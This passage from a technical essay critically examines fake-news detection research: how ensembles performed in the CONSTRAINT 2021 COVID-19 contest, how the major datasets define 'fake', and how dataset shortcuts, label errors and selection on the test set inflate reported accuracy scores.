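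Averaging also does not correct errors that the models make on average. If every model tends to give a certain fake article a score of about 0.3, the ensemble's score will also be about 0.3, and the ensemble will misclassify the article more consistently than any single model.

Fine-tuned news classifiers are likely to make the same mistakes because they learn from the same articles and labels, their pretraining texts overlap, and none of them can look anything up. If someone mislabelled a test post, good models will probably all be marked wrong for classifying it correctly.

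### The CONSTRAINT contest

The contest was part of the CONSTRAINT workshop at AAAI 2021, an artificial intelligence conference. According to *Overview of CONSTRAINT 2021 Shared Tasks* (Patwa, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021), 166 teams took part. Each team could submit up to five sets of predictions for the test posts, and only the best set counted. The organisers' baseline, a support vector machine trained on weighted word counts, had an accuracy of 93.3%.

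*A transformer based approach for fighting COVID-19 fake news* (Shifath, Khan and Islam, 2021) reports 1,120 real and 1,020 fake posts in the test set. Because the classes are close in size and the scores are high, F1 and accuracy are nearly equal, and either can be used to estimate the number of errors.

Das, Basak and Dutta (2021), in *A Heuristic-driven Ensemble Framework for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, removed usernames, links and emojis from the posts and then fine-tuned six models, including XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Their best ensemble on the test set combined RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, XLNet and DeBERTa by soft voting, and it tied for eighth place in the contest.

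| System | F1 on the test set | Errors in 2,140 posts |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.953 | 101 |
| DeBERTa | 0.964 | 77 |
| XLNet | 0.966 | 73 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 0.969 | 66 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.970 | 64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.972 | 60 |
| Soft voting over four models | 0.9831 | 36 |
| Contest winner | 0.9869 | 28 |
| Soft voting plus lookup table | 0.9883 | 25 |

Soft voting removed 24 of RoBERTa's 60 errors. The same result can be reported as a gain of 1.1 percentage points or as a 40% reduction in errors, which sounds more impressive.

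A single larger model did at least as well as the ensemble. Das and colleagues used the base versions of their models, while Chen and colleagues' RoBERTa-large made 30 errors on its own in the same contest. Judging by the number of layers and the length of the vectors, a large model needs about 3.6 times as much computation as a base model, or roughly as much as four base models. The teams trained their models differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but an ensemble should still be compared with a single model that needs the same total computation.

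Hard voting over RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and XLNet shows how much the models' errors overlap. Their error rates were 2.8%, 3.0% and 3.4%. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong with probability

$$e_1e_2 + e_1e_3 + e_2e_3 - 2e_1e_2e_3 = 0.0028.$$

The majority would then be right 99.7% of the time and make about 6 errors. The observed score was 0.9804, or 42 errors. The three models made about 197 errors in total, at least 84 of them on posts that the majority got wrong.

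Hard voting did worse with an even number of models. Adding DeBERTa to these three raised the errors from 42 to 55, while soft voting over the same four models made 36. Ties are a likely cause, since four votes can split evenly and hard voting then needs an arbitrary rule. The averages used in soft voting almost never tie.

Other teams' results also favour combining different types of model. Li and colleagues, who finished third, trained two ensembles of five models, with each model in an ensemble trained on a different four-fifths of the data. F1 was 0.976 for the ensemble with only one type of model and 0.981 for the one with different types, a difference of about 11 posts. They then raised F1 to 0.985 by adding to the training data any test post that the ensemble had classified with a probability above 0.95. The added posts had the ensemble's own labels rather than the true ones, but the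 system was still trained on the wording of the test posts, so this part of the gain did not come from combining models.

Gundapu and Mamidi's average of three models made 31 errors, compared with 40 for BERT, its best member. That was enough for fifth place.

Stacking, which trains a second model to combine the predictions, was no better than averaging them. Shifath and colleagues combined eight models, including GPT-2 and BART, with a small neural network. It reached an accuracy of 0.984 on the validation posts, compared with 0.979 for their best single model. Using a random forest or a support vector machine as the combiner gave 0.9785 and 0.9789, no better than the single model. On the test set, the neural network reached 0.980, or 43 errors, and finished 20th. Shifath and colleagues describe training the combiner on the models' predictions for training posts, which may have led it to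 give those predictions too much weight. But it made nine more errors than on the validation set, a difference that could also be due to chance.

### A lookup table of usernames and web domains

After the contest, Das and colleagues added a rule that never reads what a post claims. For every username and web domain in the training posts, they counted how often it appeared in posts labelled real and in posts labelled fake. For a domain $d$,

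$$P(\text{real} \mid d) = \frac{n_{\text{real}}(d)}{n_{\text{real}}(d) + n_{\text{fake}}(d)}.$$

The rule works in this order:

1. If the post contains a username whose share of real or fake training posts exceeds 0.88, output that label.
2. Otherwise, if the post links to a domain whose share exceeds 0.88, output that label.
3. Otherwise, use the ensemble's answer.

If a post has several usernames or several links, the rule averages their shares.

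Some of the entries show why this works so well. In the training data, news.sky occurs 274 times and medscape.com 258 times, all in posts labelled real. The satirical sites thespoof.com and newsthump.com occur 253 and 68 times, all in posts labelled fake. Together, these four domains occur 853 times in a training set of 6,420 posts. The username DrTedros, which belongs to the head of the World Health Organization, occurs 110 times, always in real posts.

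The lookup table cut the errors from 36 to 25, three fewer than the contest winner made. Domains alone prevented ten errors, and usernames alone prevented one.

The threshold matters a great deal. Without it, the rule follows any majority, however slim or however few posts it comes from, and makes 101 errors. For example, theguardian.com appears only six times in the training data, five of them in posts labelled fake, so the rule would label a post fake for linking to the Guardian unless a username had already determined its label.

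Das and colleagues give two examples of corrected posts. One was a headline about Donald Trump's indoor rally. The ensemble had labelled it fake, and the rule changed the label to "real" because the post linked to news.sky. The other post, which contains no obvious falsehood, invited readers to a live conversation with @drsanjaygupta, a doctor and television correspondent. The ensemble had labelled it real, and the rule changed the label to "fake", matching the dataset, because the username had appeared mostly in posts labelled fake.

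The improvement is therefore evidence about the dataset. For some of the posts that are hardest for the four language models to classify, the poster and the linked site predict the label better than the models do. The rule can't tell a true article from a false one on the same site, and it provides no information about sites that weren't in the data used to build it.

The same authors tried a similar rule on longer news items from FakeNewsNet, a collection of political and celebrity news, in *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection in Tweets* (Das, Basak and Dutta, 2021). The best of four models had an F1 of 0.865. Soft voting over all four raised F1 to 0.872, and adding a model that read the full articles raised it to 0.877. A lookup table of authors and news outlets then raised it to 0.901. On both datasets, information about the source helped at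 least as much as adding the last few models.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

For an accuracy $\hat{a}$ measured on $N$ independent test posts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{a} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{N}}.$$

For the four-model ensemble, with $\hat{a} = 0.983$ and $N = 2{,}140$, the margin is 0.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 97.8% (about 48 errors) to 98.9% (about 24). The scores of the top fifteen teams all lie inside it, from 98.27% (37 errors) to the winner's 98.69% (28 errors). The baseline made 143 errors, which is far outside the interval. The contest is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuned transformers beat a simple word-count model on these posts, but it does little to show which of the leading systems is best.

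Comparing confidence intervals is a crude way to compare two models that classified the same posts, because it doesn't account for how often they were right or wrong on the same ones. McNemar's test uses only the posts that exactly one model got right. Let $b$ be the number that only model A got right, and $c$ the number that only model B got right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these posts is equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

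The ensemble made 36 errors and the winner 28, but the result of the test depends on how many errors they shared:

| Errors in common | Only the winner right | Only the ensemble right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 24 | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 24 | 16 | 0.27 |

So the same two scores can give strong evidence of a difference or almost none. Researchers need each model's answer to every post to run the test, which is a good reason to publish predictions along with scores.

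In their follow-up paper, Das and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare soft voting with each of its member models. On the COVID-19 test posts, all the p-values rounded to zero, so the ensemble's advantage over its members is very unlikely to be due to chance in which posts were sampled. The evidence was weaker on FakeNewsNet, where the p-value for the comparison with RoBERTa was 0.045. They ran many such tests, and this result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

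Their test statistics also indicate how many errors the models shared. The statistic for XLNet on the COVID-19 test posts is 11. This appears to be the smaller of the counts $b$ and $c$, since that reading reproduces the p-value they give for XLNet on the validation posts. On that reading, soft voting corrected about 48 of XLNet's errors and introduced 11 new ones. XLNet also made the other 25 of the ensemble's 36 errors. The statistic for DeBERTa is 5, so it shared about 31 of the 36. Voting removed most of the errors peculiar to one model, and most of the remaining errors were ones the models had in common.

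### Choosing a model by its test score

Das and colleagues tried four soft-voting ensembles, all including RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and XLNet. The validation set also has 2,140 posts, so the error counts are comparable.

| Added to the three models | Validation errors | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 37 | 41 |
| DeBERTa | 36 | 36 |
| DeBERTa and ERNIE 2.0 | 35 | 38 |
| ELECTRA and ERNIE 2.0 | 34 | 41 |

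The ensemble that scored highest on the validation set tied for last among the ensembles on the test set. Ensembles next to each other in the validation ranking differ by a single post, so the validation set gives no real basis for choosing among them. The best of the six single models also changed, from ERNIE 2.0 on the validation set to RoBERTa on the test set.

Choosing by validation score, as is usual, would have selected the ensemble with ELECTRA, which scored 0.9808 on the test set. Das and colleagues instead built the lookup table on the ensemble with DeBERTa, which was best only on the test set. They also report the lookup variant with the best test score, 0.9883, though it ranked third on the validation set. The variant that ranked first on the validation set, which used only domains, scored 0.9878 on the test set, so this second choice added one correctly classified post.

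Picking the best of several submissions can raise the score more. Suppose a team submits five equally good models, each expected to make 34 errors. Chance alone gives each count a standard deviation of about 6. If the errors were independent, the best of the five would make about 27 on average, which would have won the contest. Real submissions from one team share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but the winner was also picked from 166 teams.

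*g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021* (Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov, 2020) describes the winning team's system, which used hard voting to combine three fine-tuned copies of CT-BERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on COVID-19 tweets. The team's five submissions differed in training data and random seeds, and their results give an idea of how much scores vary.

| Training data | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
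| training and validation posts, none held out | 98.69% | 28 |
| all but 1,000 of these posts | 98.51% | 32 |
| training posts only | 98.37% | 35 |
| training posts only, other seeds | 98.32% | 36 |
| all but 1,000 of these posts, plus two other COVID-19 datasets | 98.18% | 39 |

The average is 34 errors, and only the best submission counted towards the team's place. The first submission had no validation score because the team had held out no posts, so the team could identify it as the best only from its test score.

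Luck may not be the whole explanation. The four submissions that used only contest data made steadily fewer errors as the number of training posts rose from 6,420 to 8,560, as we would expect if more data of the same kind helped. But adding the two extra datasets coincided with more errors, although they covered the same subject.

The contest rules allowed all this, and some teams openly experimented on the test set. *TUDublin team at Constraint@AAAI2021* (2021) describes its entry as an experimental study meant to check models on the test data, and reports that ensembles gave its best results. Such results are useful for comparing ideas, but they aren't unbiased estimates of accuracy on new posts.

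### Where combining added little

An ensemble can be much worse than its best member when the members differ widely in quality. *NITK_NLP at CheckThat! 2021*, by LekshmiAmmal and Madasamy, describes an entry in a contest to classify news articles as true, false, partially false or other, with only 900 articles for training. The abstract reports a macro F1 of 0.4483 for an ensemble, which took fourth place, far behind the winner's 0.8376. But the results table lists the score of 0.45 under a single model, Longformer, a transformer for long texts. Adding RoBERTa's probabilities to Longformer's lowered the macro F1 to 0.31.

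The RoBERTa model was trained on pieces of articles, each labelled the same as the whole article, but at test time it received only the first 450 tokens. LekshmiAmmal and Madasamy suspect that mislabelled articles caused the drop, though a weak partner model would be enough to explain it. Combining models worked much better in their second task, sorting articles by topic. An ensemble of two differently trained RoBERTa models raised the macro F1 from 0.77 to 0.88 and took first place. The test set had only 137 articles, so the rise in accuracy from 0.83 to 0.91 means that about 11 more were classified correctly. A passage from the middle of an article usually reveals the topic, but it may contain nothing false even if the article does.

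More elaborate ways of choosing the weights haven't helped much either. *A Large Language Model LLM Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* combined four models in six ways, including particle swarm optimisation, which tries many sets of weights and moves towards the best ones. The ensembles' accuracies ranged from 0.953 to 0.961, compared with 0.953 for the best of the four models. GPT-2 alone, which was not part of the ensembles, reached 0.963. The test set was a fifth of the 6,420 posts, so the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, more than any of these gains.

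Three of the four models in the ensemble had identical accuracy, precision, recall and F1 to four decimal places. Models with the same scores can still err on different posts, but if these three gave the same answers, no weighting of the three could improve on any one of them. Three of the six methods for choosing the weights also ended with identical scores, and two of those rely on gradients. These two had to minimize the number of validation errors, which usually doesn't change when the weights shift slightly. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so such a method may never move from its starting weights.

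Das and colleagues got a similar result with trained combiners in their follow-up paper. They fed the averaged probabilities, along with the username and domain frequencies, to logistic regression, a support vector machine, decision trees and a small neural network. The best combiner made 35 errors on the COVID-19 test posts, and plain soft voting made 36. The fixed lookup rule had removed 11 errors using the same frequencies.

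In *DRES*, Farhangian, Ensina and colleagues (2025) converted each text into vectors in 14 ways, using models from Word2Vec to Llama 3, and trained ten kinds of classifier on each version, which made 140 classifiers. Stacking all 140 gave a macro F1 of 0.941 on the COVID-19 posts. The best group of 14, which used one kind of classifier on all the versions of the text, scored 0.950.

Their own method picks a few classifiers for each article. Under each of the 14 versions, it finds the most similar training articles and checks how often close neighbours among them have different labels. It then chooses the version with the least mixed labels and takes a vote among the classifiers that did well on similar articles. This raised macro F1 on the COVID-19 posts to 0.973, although a second table in the paper gives 0.961 for what appears to be the same system. Das and colleagues got about the same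 score from one fine-tuned RoBERTa, though on a different split of the data. The gain was much larger on LIAR with all six grades of truthfulness, from 0.243 for the full stack to 0.385.

Farhangian and colleagues also calculate that a perfect selector could reach 0.995 or more on all three of their datasets. This is a poor guide to what a real selector could achieve, because with many classifiers and only two possible labels, at least one classifier will be right about almost any article, even if they are all guessing.

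In the thesis *AI Powered Fake News Classification through Advanced NLP Techniques* (2026), a hybrid ensemble scored below the best single model on both datasets. The best single model was BERT on one dataset and RoBERTa on the other.

Running an ensemble of $n$ similar models takes about $n$ times the computation of one. DRES selects classifiers for each article, but this doesn't avoid the extra computation, because it has to compute all 14 versions of an article before it can choose among them. For a service that checks millions of posts, running four models instead of one may be a lot of extra computation for a gain of one percentage point, especially if a single larger model would do as well.

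The test articles in these experiments were much like the training articles. The variance formula gives a reason to expect voting to help less on articles that differ more from the training data. If all the models have learned to associate links to certain websites with the label "fake", they will tend to fail together on articles where that pattern no longer holds. Their errors would then be more strongly correlated than on the original test set, so averaging would remove fewer of them. Adding another model trained on the same posts would do little to fix this, but one with different training data or access to outside evidence would be more likely to make different mistakes.

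## What do the datasets count as fake?

The meaning of a test score depends on who assigned the dataset's labels and whether they judged claims, articles or publishers. Researchers report accuracy on all three kinds of label as "fake news detection", although the tasks have little in common.

### How researchers built five common datasets

A dash means that the dataset's description gives no dates.

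| Dataset | Size | Period | Text | Who judged | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 44,898 articles | 2016–2017 | full articles | PolitiFact and Wikipedia, for the fake sites | publisher |
| LIAR | 12,836 statements | mostly 2007–2016 | 17.9 tokens on average | PolitiFact editors | claim |
| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact part | 1,056 articles | – | full articles | PolitiFact journalists | article or its main claim |
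| FakeNewsNet, GossipCop part | 22,140 articles | – | full articles | GossipCop, for the fakes only | story if fake, publisher if real |
| WELFake | 72,134 articles | – | headlines and articles | builders of four older datasets | varies |
| NELA-GT-2018 | 713,534 articles | February–November 2018 | headlines and articles | eight rating organisations | publisher |

ISOT, from the University of Victoria in Canada, has the simplest rule. Every real article comes from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Cultural Cartography's *corpus_isot_fake_news*, a cleaned copy, leaves out the 654 articles of ten words or fewer. Judging by the class shares that Thibault and colleagues give for the full version, nearly all of these are labelled fake. A classifier can therefore call any almost empty text in the original fake and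 nearly always be right.

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of individual claims that PolitiFact editors had rated pants-fire, false, barely-true, half-true, mostly-true or true. In one, the politician Nancy Pelosi says that everybody will have lower rates and better care under the health care law. PolitiFact rated it false because the study her staff cited suggested that some people would pay more. The rating depends on the word "everybody" and on a study outside the text.

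*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) uses PolitiFact's verdicts to label political news. For celebrity news it uses GossipCop, a site that rated stories from 0 to 10, and counts any story rated below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories were rated below 5, which left too few real ones, so Shu and colleagues took their real celebrity articles from a single outlet, E! Online, and treated all of them as true. A classifier can therefore do well on the celebrity news by recognising E! Online's house style.

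GossipCop did not link to the articles it debunked, so software had to find them. GossipCop's headlines state the correction, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report". The software deleted negative words such as "NOT" and searched Google for the rest. This search can also return another outlet's version of the story, or an article that denies the rumour, and the dataset would then include that text as "fake".

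Fact-checkers concentrate on popular stories, so Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019), in *NELA-GT-2018*, set out to collect articles regardless of popularity. They downloaded the feeds of 194 outlets twice a day, gathered ratings of the outlets and proposed using these in place of article labels. NewsGuard rates credibility and transparency, AllSides rates political bias, and the Pew Research Center recorded how far liberal and conservative readers trust each outlet. Forty outlets had no rating. Researchers have to decide which ratings amount to "fake", so two accuracy figures on NELA-GT may refer to different definitions.

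Later editions changed the outlets and the raters. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) has 1.12 million articles from 260 outlets, with ratings from seven organisations. *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) has nearly 1.8 million articles from 519 outlets, with ratings only from Media Bias/Fact Check. According to Stevens's *Training Misinformation Detection Models*, the 2021 edition has about 1.9 million articles from 367 outlets, 348 of them rated.

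WELFake merges four older datasets, which its page, *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*, lists as Kaggle, McIntire, Reuters and BuzzFeed Political. The page gives preventing overfitting as a reason for the merger. More variety should help with that, but each part keeps its own rule for what is fake, and the parts may contain different shares of fakes. If one part were 90% fake and another 90% real, a classifier could reach 90% accuracy on those two just by recognising which part an article came from.

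These choices largely determine how hard a test is. A full article contains hundreds of words in its publisher's style, and ISOT labels articles by publisher. LIAR's statements are about 18 tokens long, and all of them, true or false, come from one fact-checking site. The same politicians also appear under several truth grades. Style is therefore a much weaker clue to the label in LIAR, and a model without outside evidence has little else to use.

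### A hidden change in the test set

The mix of classes matters too, and published scores sometimes reveal a mix that differs from the dataset's. Let $\pi$ be the share of test items in the class for which a paper reports precision $P$ and recall $R$. The model misses $\pi(1-R)$ of all items and wrongly flags $\pi R(1-P)/P$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \pi\left(1 - R + \frac{R(1-P)}{P}\right).$$

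On GossipCop, Shu and colleagues' best text-only model, a small neural network, had an accuracy of 0.723, a precision of 0.751 and a recall of 0.701. Putting these values into the equation gives $\pi = 0.52$, and their other text classifiers give about the same value. The full GossipCop collection is 76% real, so they must have tested on a roughly balanced selection. An accuracy of 72% is a modest success on that selection, but on the full collection it would be worse than the 76% a model gets by calling everything real.

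### Why LIAR scores run from 27% to 98%

Wang's best text-only model chose the right grade out of six for 27.0% of the test statements. Adding all the details about the speaker, such as party, job and past ratings, raised this to 27.4%. The gain is about five statements out of 1,283, well within the margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. Adding any single detail lowered the score. The version that added only the speaker's name did best on the validation set but scored 24.8% on the test set.

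Six-class scores have risen only slightly since. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) found only three other six-class results that didn't use speaker details, and the best was 34.5%. In *United We Predict*, an ensemble that feeds vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and an older type of network into decision trees reached 40% on the official split. BERT alone scored 26%. RoBERTa alone scored 20%, about what a model would get by always choosing the most common grade. Even Wang's logistic regression did better than that RoBERTa, so part of the ensemble's unusually large gain may be due to poorly trained members.

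*United We Predict* also cites LIAR results of 41% for a six-class ensemble by Pillai, 60.8% for a two-class ensemble by Hansrajh and colleagues, and 94% for a two-class ensemble by Parthiban and colleagues. *An Ensemble-Based Framework for Detecting Fake News and Mitigating Digital Misinformation* reports 90%. *A Robust Hybrid Ensemble Model with Deep Feature Engineering Techniques* (Holla and Kavitha, 2025) reports the highest figure, 98.63%.

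| Model | Classes | Accuracy on LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest grade | 6 | 20.8% |
| Wang, text only | 6 | 27.0% |
| Wang, text and speaker details | 6 | 27.4% |
| *United We Predict*, ensemble | 6 | 40% |
| Pillai, ensemble | 6 | 41% |
| Always "true", grades split three and three | 2 | 56% |
| Hansrajh and colleagues, ensemble | 2 | 60.8% |
| *An Ensemble-Based Framework* | not stated in the abstract | 90% |
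| Parthiban and colleagues, ensemble | 2 | 94% |
| Holla and Kavitha, ensemble | not stated in the abstract | 98.63% |

Much of the first jump in accuracy comes from reducing six classes to two. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts pants-fire, false and barely-true as fake and the other three grades as true, which makes 56% of the statements true. An accuracy of 60.8% is therefore only a small improvement on always answering "true". In Yuan and Zobel's version of LIAR, where one class apparently makes up 67% of the test set, 60.8% would be worse than always choosing that class.

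Researchers disagree about which LIAR grades count as fake. Thibault and colleagues sort the dataset into 52% true, 28% false and 20% mixed. By Wang's counts, no two grades cover more than 41% of the statements, so the "true" category in Thibault's split must include a third grade. That grade appears to be barely-true, which the *Benchmark Study* counts as fake.

Leaving out the middle grades, half-true and barely-true, makes the task easier still. It removes the 32% to 41% of statements that mix accurate and inaccurate elements, so a classifier only has to separate clear cases.

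Speaker information can reveal a statement's label. For each speaker, LIAR lists how many statements PolitiFact had rated pants-fire, false, barely-true, half-true and mostly-true. Wang warns that these counts include the statement to be classified, and that researchers must subtract it first. For Mitt Romney, whose counts are 19, 32, 34, 58 and 33, one statement hardly matters. But if PolitiFact has rated a speaker only once, the one nonzero count shows the label, and five zeros mean "true", the only grade without a count. *X-CapsNet For Fake News Detection* (2023) is one study that uses speaker profiles with these counts. The leak doesn't help every model, since Wang's model with text and past ratings scored 24.1%. Researchers who use the counts still need to report whether they subtracted the statement being classified.

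The split also affects measured accuracy. Wang published fixed training, validation and test sets, but researchers can pool the statements and divide them again. If they first balance the classes by copying statements from the smaller one, a random split puts copies of the same statement in both the training and test sets, and the model can label those test statements correctly by remembering them.

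Combining models explains little of the range in scores. BERT alone scored 92% in Parthiban and colleagues' study, while no model in Yuan and Zobel's comparison exceeded 68%. Most of that gap must come from how the researchers prepared the data or measured the result.

### What lies behind 98.63%?

Holla and Kavitha's system turns each text into weighted word counts and compresses them with a neural network. It then drops features a correlation test marks as irrelevant, passes the rest to three classifiers, one based on BERT, and combines their outputs by weighted vote. The abstract names these components and reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on LIAR and on FA-KES, a collection of 804 articles about the Syrian war. It doesn't state how many classes they used, how they divided the data or whether the model received speaker information. Any of these could change a LIAR score by tens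 of points.

The score of 98.63% can't come from a single run on Wang's 1,283 test statements, because 17 errors would give 98.67% and 18 would give 98.60%. It comes either from a different test set or from averaging several runs.

Precision was 98.32% and recall 98.90%. If both describe one of two classes, the formula above gives that class a share of 49%. The three-and-three grouping would give 44% or 56%. Holla and Kavitha may have grouped the grades differently, left some out or balanced the classes by resampling. Copying statements before the split could alone produce a score near 99%, but the abstract does not show whether they did this.

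On FA-KES they report 98.75% accuracy, 97.7% precision and 100% recall. The formula gives a share of 53% here, which matches the dataset's share of real articles. The 100% recall therefore seems to mean that the system labeled every real article as real, and that all its errors were fakes labeled as real. Two errors in 160 articles would produce these figures, as would three in 240. With so few articles, one more error would lower the accuracy by about half a percentage point.

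The LIAR result may still be correct, but it can't be compared with Wang's 27.4%, and without the missing details it is very weak evidence that an ensemble can tell true political statements from false ones.

### Testing the datasets instead of the models

Thibault and colleagues assessed 45 claim and passage datasets, which they chose from a collection of 75. The 45 include two of the five datasets in the first table, ISOT and LIAR. They ran three tests where the data allowed.

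The keyword test measures how well common words alone predict the label. Thibault and colleagues trained a random forest on the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, after removing words like "the", and compared its macro F1 with the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Six claim datasets and six passage datasets failed the test. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, all 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are labelled false, as are 99.6% of those that mention Biden. A model trained on this dataset could learn to treat a politician's name as a sign of falsehood.

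The date test uses only the time of publication. If real and fake items come from different months, a classifier can succeed by recognising the events of those months. On Twitter16, a set of 818 tweets, a classifier using only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which encode when it was posted, reached a macro F1 of 95.9%.

For the feasibility test, eight human experts judged 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each. They marked each claim as possible to check from the text alone, possible with a web search, or impossible. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" is impossible to check because a reader can't tell which senator is meant. A language model made the same judgement on 300 items per dataset, including the passage datasets. Each of the nine annotators, including the model, found that at least half of the claims could not be judged without a search. Even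 with a search, 24 of the 29 datasets failed a lenient standard that allows up to a quarter of the items to be impossible to check.

Four of the five datasets that met the standard consist mainly of claims derived from Wikipedia, search queries or question-and-answer pairs. Claims like these tend to be self-contained, while people giving speeches or writing posts assume that their audience knows the context.

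| | ISOT | LIAR | FA-KES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent words, macro F1 | 91.8% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| Dates, macro F1 | 87.7% | not tested | 50.1% |
| At least 75% of items can be judged with a search | yes | no | yes |

On ISOT, 40 words are enough for a macro F1 above 90%, so a transformer's 99% should be compared with that score. The passages are long enough to judge whether they are true, but a classifier can score well without doing so.

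In LIAR, by contrast, the frequent words were no help. Given the class shares that Thibault and colleagues report, the macro F1 of 39.5% is exactly what a model gets by calling every statement true. But more than a quarter of the statements can't be judged even with a search. A two-class model that guessed on these and got all the rest right would score at most about 88%. This ceiling is rough, because the human estimate for LIAR rests on about 42 statements and tone or topic may allow better guesses than a coin toss. Even so, it is hard to explain a text-only score of 98.63% by an ability to judge truth.

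FA-KES passed all three tests, so neither common words nor dates explain Holla and Kavitha's 98.75% on it. Their model could still have used another shortcut, such as rarer words.

### GPT-4 as a baseline

Thibault and colleagues also tested an early-2024 version of GPT-4 on 24 claim datasets without training it on any of them. The model could not learn a dataset's particular word patterns from the training set, so those patterns inflate its score less.

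| Dataset | F1 with search | F1 without search |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 44.8% | 50.7% |
| LIAR-New | 69.7% | 63.6% |
| FEVER | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Snopes Fact-news | 90.6% | 81.4% |
| Twitter16 | 49.2% | 55.8% |

On Twitter16, GPT-4 did far worse than the classifier that was given only three digits of the tweet's ID number. The classifier had less information about the world, so the comparison shows that Twitter16 is not a valid test of knowledge. Adding search raised GPT-4's F1 on 14 of the 24 datasets and lowered it on the other ten, including LIAR. Newer models have long since surpassed this version of GPT-4, and Thibault and colleagues present its scores as a temporary point of comparison. They also warn that GPT-4's training data may have included some of the claims and their verdicts.

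### When the label marks a sound answer wrong

LIAR-New is a set of 1,957 PolitiFact claims from October 2021 to November 2022. For 100 cases in which the answer from GPT-4 with search differed from the label, two of the researchers compared its explanation with PolitiFact's article. They initially agreed on 60 cases. After discussing the rest, they judged the reasoning valid in 55 of the 100 cases, wrong in 30 and open to interpretation in 15. Among 100 answers that matched the label, only one was judged wrong by both researchers.

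Some of these conflicts come from timing. In April 2022, PolitiFact gave a rating of mostly true to a claim that inflation had risen in every month of the Biden presidency. The model, using data up to January 2024, called the claim false, which was correct by then. In another case, PolitiFact rated a true statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the model received only the statement.

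The effect on a score can be large. If a model's answers match the labels on 70 of 100 claims, and the 30 mismatches divide as in this check, about nine are real mistakes and four or five are debatable, so the error rate is closer to 10% than to 30%. The proportions vary between datasets. On FEVER, where the answers came from the older GPT-3.5, both annotators accepted the model's answer in 38 of 100 mismatches and rejected it in 34. On MM-COVID, a set of claims about the pandemic, they accepted it in 39 of 70 and rejected it in three.

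A fine-tuned classifier outputs a label without reasons, so nobody can check it this way. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy and F1 alone can't fairly compare such classifiers with models that explain their answers. They tried to automate the check by having GPT-4 rate how strongly an explanation contradicts the fact-checking article. GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict in 68% of cases. If those cases were the 85 mismatches with a clear verdict, always answering "valid" would have agreed in 65% of them, so Thibault and colleagues are right not to recommend GPT-4's rating as a main measure.

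### How label errors limit comparisons

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the items in a two-label test set is mislabeled. On those items, correct answers are scored as errors and errors as correct answers. A model's measured accuracy can therefore differ from its true accuracy by up to $\varepsilon$, and the measured gap between two models can differ from the true gap by up to $2\varepsilon$. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a lead of less than four percentage points could, in the worst case, belong to the less accurate model.

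A test set of 2,000 articles labelled by publisher might contain 40 wrong labels, where an unreliable site published a true story or a reliable site published a false one. Model A classifies every article correctly and scores 98%. Model B has learned to recognise the publishers. It repeats all 40 wrong labels and disagrees with the labels on ten other articles, so it scores 99.5%, although its real accuracy is 97.5%. More test articles of the same kind would not correct the ranking, because the wrong labels follow a pattern that model B has learned.

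People can disagree with fact-checkers' labels too. Wang sampled 200 of PolitiFact's reports to see whether a second reader would agree with the ratings, and found a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.82. Given LIAR's class shares, that corresponds to choosing the same one of six grades about 85% of the time. Many of the disagreements are probably between neighbouring grades, and these matter less when the six grades are merged into two classes, unless the dividing line falls between those neighbours.

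Thibault and colleagues recommend that researchers check the evaluation in every paper on misinformation detection and report the result in the methods section, even if only in a paragraph. At a minimum, researchers should read 25 random cases that the model got right and 25 that it got wrong, including the input, output and label for each. They should also run measurements such as the keyword, date and feasibility tests, and state which problems they could not rule out. For instance, researchers who test a system only on one country's politics should report that limitation. For models that write explanations, Thibault and colleagues advise trusting only large differences that hold up over many repeated measurements.

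Reading 50 cases would almost certainly expose a dataset in which a quarter of the items are impossible to judge. It works less well for finding the small share of wrong labels that matters when scores are near 99%. In the example above, all 40 of model A's apparent errors are wrong labels, so reading any 25 of them would reveal the problem. Model B's wrong labels are among its 1,990 apparent successes, and a random sample of 25 successes would miss all of them about 60% of the time. A test that predicts the labels from publisher names alone would be much more likely to expose the problem with model B.

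## What does a 99% score on the ISOT corpus measure?

A 99% score on ISOT mostly measures how well a model can tell Reuters articles, which make up the whole "real" class, from articles on other websites. Verma analyzed such a score in an audit of a popular copy of ISOT on the data-sharing site Kaggle.

### Leakage and shortcuts

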